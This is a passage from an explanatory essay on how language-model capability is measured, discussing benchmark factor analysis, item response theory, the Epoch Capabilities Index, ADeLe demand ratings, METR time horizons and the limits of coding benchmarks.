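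An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common and rose with model size. Kearns proposed a model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores along an S-shaped curve. It produced two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36%. He attributes the improvement to separating size from ability. However, a version with the S-shaped curve and no role for size gave almost the same factors, at 41% and 37%, so the improvement probably came mostly from the curve.

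Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time, estimating abilities from the other 18, and predicting the highest fifth of scores on the missing task. The average squared error was 1.16 for his method, 1.47 for an earlier method that also used the other tasks, and 3.56 for model size alone. His method beat the earlier one on 12 of 19 tasks, but it would win at least that many by luck about 18% of the time, and a single task accounts for about 70% of the difference in average error. The study therefore gives no clear reason to prefer his method. There is better support for the finding that scores on other tasks predict scores on a new one much better than model size does.

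### Whether success on one task predicts success on the next

These correlations show that a model that outscores other models on one test will probably outscore them on another. Task solvability instead concerns whether a given model that solves some tasks will solve the next one.

Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested this with 316 tasks from 31 tables of data on subjects such as income, health and transport. They hid one column, showed the model the rest of a row without worked examples, and asked about the hidden value. They scored each task by AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random case with the outcome than to a random case without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

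GPT-4o-mini scored above 0.9 on some tasks and no better than guessing on others, often within the same table. Differences between tables accounted for only 19% of the variation in its scores, so knowing that it predicted several columns of a health survey well would be little help in judging how it would do on the next column. Part of the reason is that some columns are hard for any method to predict. When the researchers divided each score by that of a conventional program trained on the answers, the share of variation between tables rose to 53%. The model was therefore stronger in some subjects than in others, but users care whether a prediction is right, however hard the column is.

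Asking the smaller models how well they would do did not help predict their performance, but the spread of their predictions was a better guide. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.84 on the tasks where its predictions varied most, compared with 0.72 overall, perhaps because a model without useful information gives nearly everyone the same risk. The study used an unusual kind of task and models from 2023 and 2024, so newer models may be more consistent. It still shows that test scores can be highly correlated across models even when each model's results are very uneven.

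### The choice of tasks and the problem of difficulty

A count of solved tasks depends on which tasks researchers include. Suppose model A solves 80% of language tasks and 20% of mathematics tasks, and model B does the reverse. On a collection of 30 language tasks and 10 mathematics tasks, A solves 26 and B solves 14. If the collection instead has 10 language tasks and 30 mathematics tasks, B solves 26 and A solves 14.

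Random selection would remove this bias, but small samples would still give imprecise estimates. If a model can solve 60% of a large pool of tasks, the number it solves in a random sample of 22 will fall between 9 and 17 about 95% of the time. There is also no agreed pool to sample from, because nobody has a list of all the tasks people might give a model.

Weighting tasks by difficulty is hard because people are poor judges of which tasks are difficult for models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. In Dai and Fan's counting test, an unusual separator made a leading model miscount a short row of letters, at a time when models were solving research-level mathematics. People find advanced mathematics hard partly because it takes years to learn and strains their memory. A model has been trained on far more mathematics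 than any person has read, but it may process a row of identical symbols in a way that makes them easy to confuse.

Some of the same tasks seem to be difficult for different language models. In Ren and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini's scores followed a small Llama model's more closely than the conventional program's. A task's difficulty for one language model therefore predicts its difficulty for another better than a general measure of the task's predictability does.

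### Item difficulty models

Psychometricians estimate difficulty from the answers themselves. In the simplest version of item response theory, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

A program finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit a table of right and wrong answers. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher.

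This allows comparisons between models that took different tests, as long as other models link the tests. Suppose model X gets 73% on questions of difficulty −1, and model Y gets 50% on questions of difficulty 1. X has an ability of 0 and Y an ability of 1, so Y is stronger despite its lower score, though both might count as having solved one task.

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI explains that each benchmark has its own S-shaped curve linking a model's index to its expected score. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If a benchmark has its midpoint at 140 and a slope of 0.1 per point, the curve predicts scores of 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73% for GPT-5. With a slope of 0.3, it predicts 5% and 95%, and the benchmark would saturate soon after GPT-5. Epoch AI reports that the index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models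 in 2026.

The index still assumes that one number is enough to measure capability, but the Claude component and the tasks that only models find hard both give reason to doubt this. Its units are also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares them to IQ points, whose spacing depends on the assumptions of a statistical model. A rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 140 to 150. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes its method of combining benchmarks as an early attempt.

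### Rated demand levels

Another approach rates what questions require before any model's results come in. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as reasoning and subject knowledge. A language model applies each rubric to each question, which gives every question a profile of 18 numbers. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that these ratings describe what a fully competent solver would need.

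Plotting a model's success rate against the level of one demand then gives an estimate of the matching ability. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right at reasoning level 2, 70% at level 3 and 30% at level 4. Its success rate falls to 50% at about level 3.5, which is the estimate of its reasoning ability. The model would score about 90% on a benchmark of level 2 questions and about 30% on one of level 4 questions, although its ability is the same. A separate program, called an assessor, learns from the full profiles and the model's past results to predict whether the model will get a new question right.

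ADeLe, the published set of rated questions, has 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, *ADeLe v1.0*). *Nature* published the study in 2026 (AlphaGalileo, *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*). ADeLe's scales improve on a common factor because they don't depend on which models took the tests, so they keep their meaning when new models arrive.

The accuracy of the ratings depends on the rubrics and the model that applies them. The ratings don't reflect sources of difficulty that no rubric covers, such as an unusual separator between symbols. The tested model can also find an answer without the reasoning the question is rated as requiring, for example by comparing the options, and its success would still raise its estimated reasoning ability.

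### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures difficulty by how long tasks take skilled people. It times people on a range of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, a model completes a task that takes a person time t with probability

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Someone who needs 80% reliability would therefore describe the same model as having a horizon of 15 minutes.

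Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The unit is easy to understand, and the scale has no fixed upper limit. Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks includes METR's results for models from GPT-2 XL to Claude Opus 4.5.

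By late 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Measuring their horizons requires many tasks that take people several days, and timing people on such tasks is slow and expensive. If a model completes nearly all the tasks in a collection, its horizon is extrapolated from very few failures. The method also assumes that human effort indicates difficulty. That may work reasonably well within software, but a horizon of eight hours on coding tasks doesn't mean that a model can do any eight-hour job. Tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring are also easier to delegate than most work.

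### Coding tests and coding work

In software, benchmark results can be compared directly with practical use because developers leave records of what they produce. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model changes the project's code, and a program runs tests to check whether the change works. For a time, the benchmark was among the most widely quoted measures of coding ability.

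In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a benchmark (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, so a reader can't correct for both by adding or subtracting a few points. A higher score didn't guarantee a better programmer, even though real problems and automatic tests had made the benchmark look close to actual work.

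A project's maintainers may also reject a change that passes every test because it is hard to read, duplicates existing code, or alters more than it needs to. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from the coding company Cognition, tries to account for this by grading changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Code that a maintainer would merge is closer to what users want than code that only passes tests, but maintainers have different standards and a grader has to predict their decisions.

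Even code that maintainers accept may not lead to much more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). This gap could arise even if the code was good, because developers still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what goes wrong. For example, if writing code took 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before, the time per release would fall by 23% and developers could make 30% more releases. Even an accurate coding test could therefore be a poor guide to how much more software people will release. Downloads did not rise to match the extra activity either, so much of the additional code may have reached few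 users.
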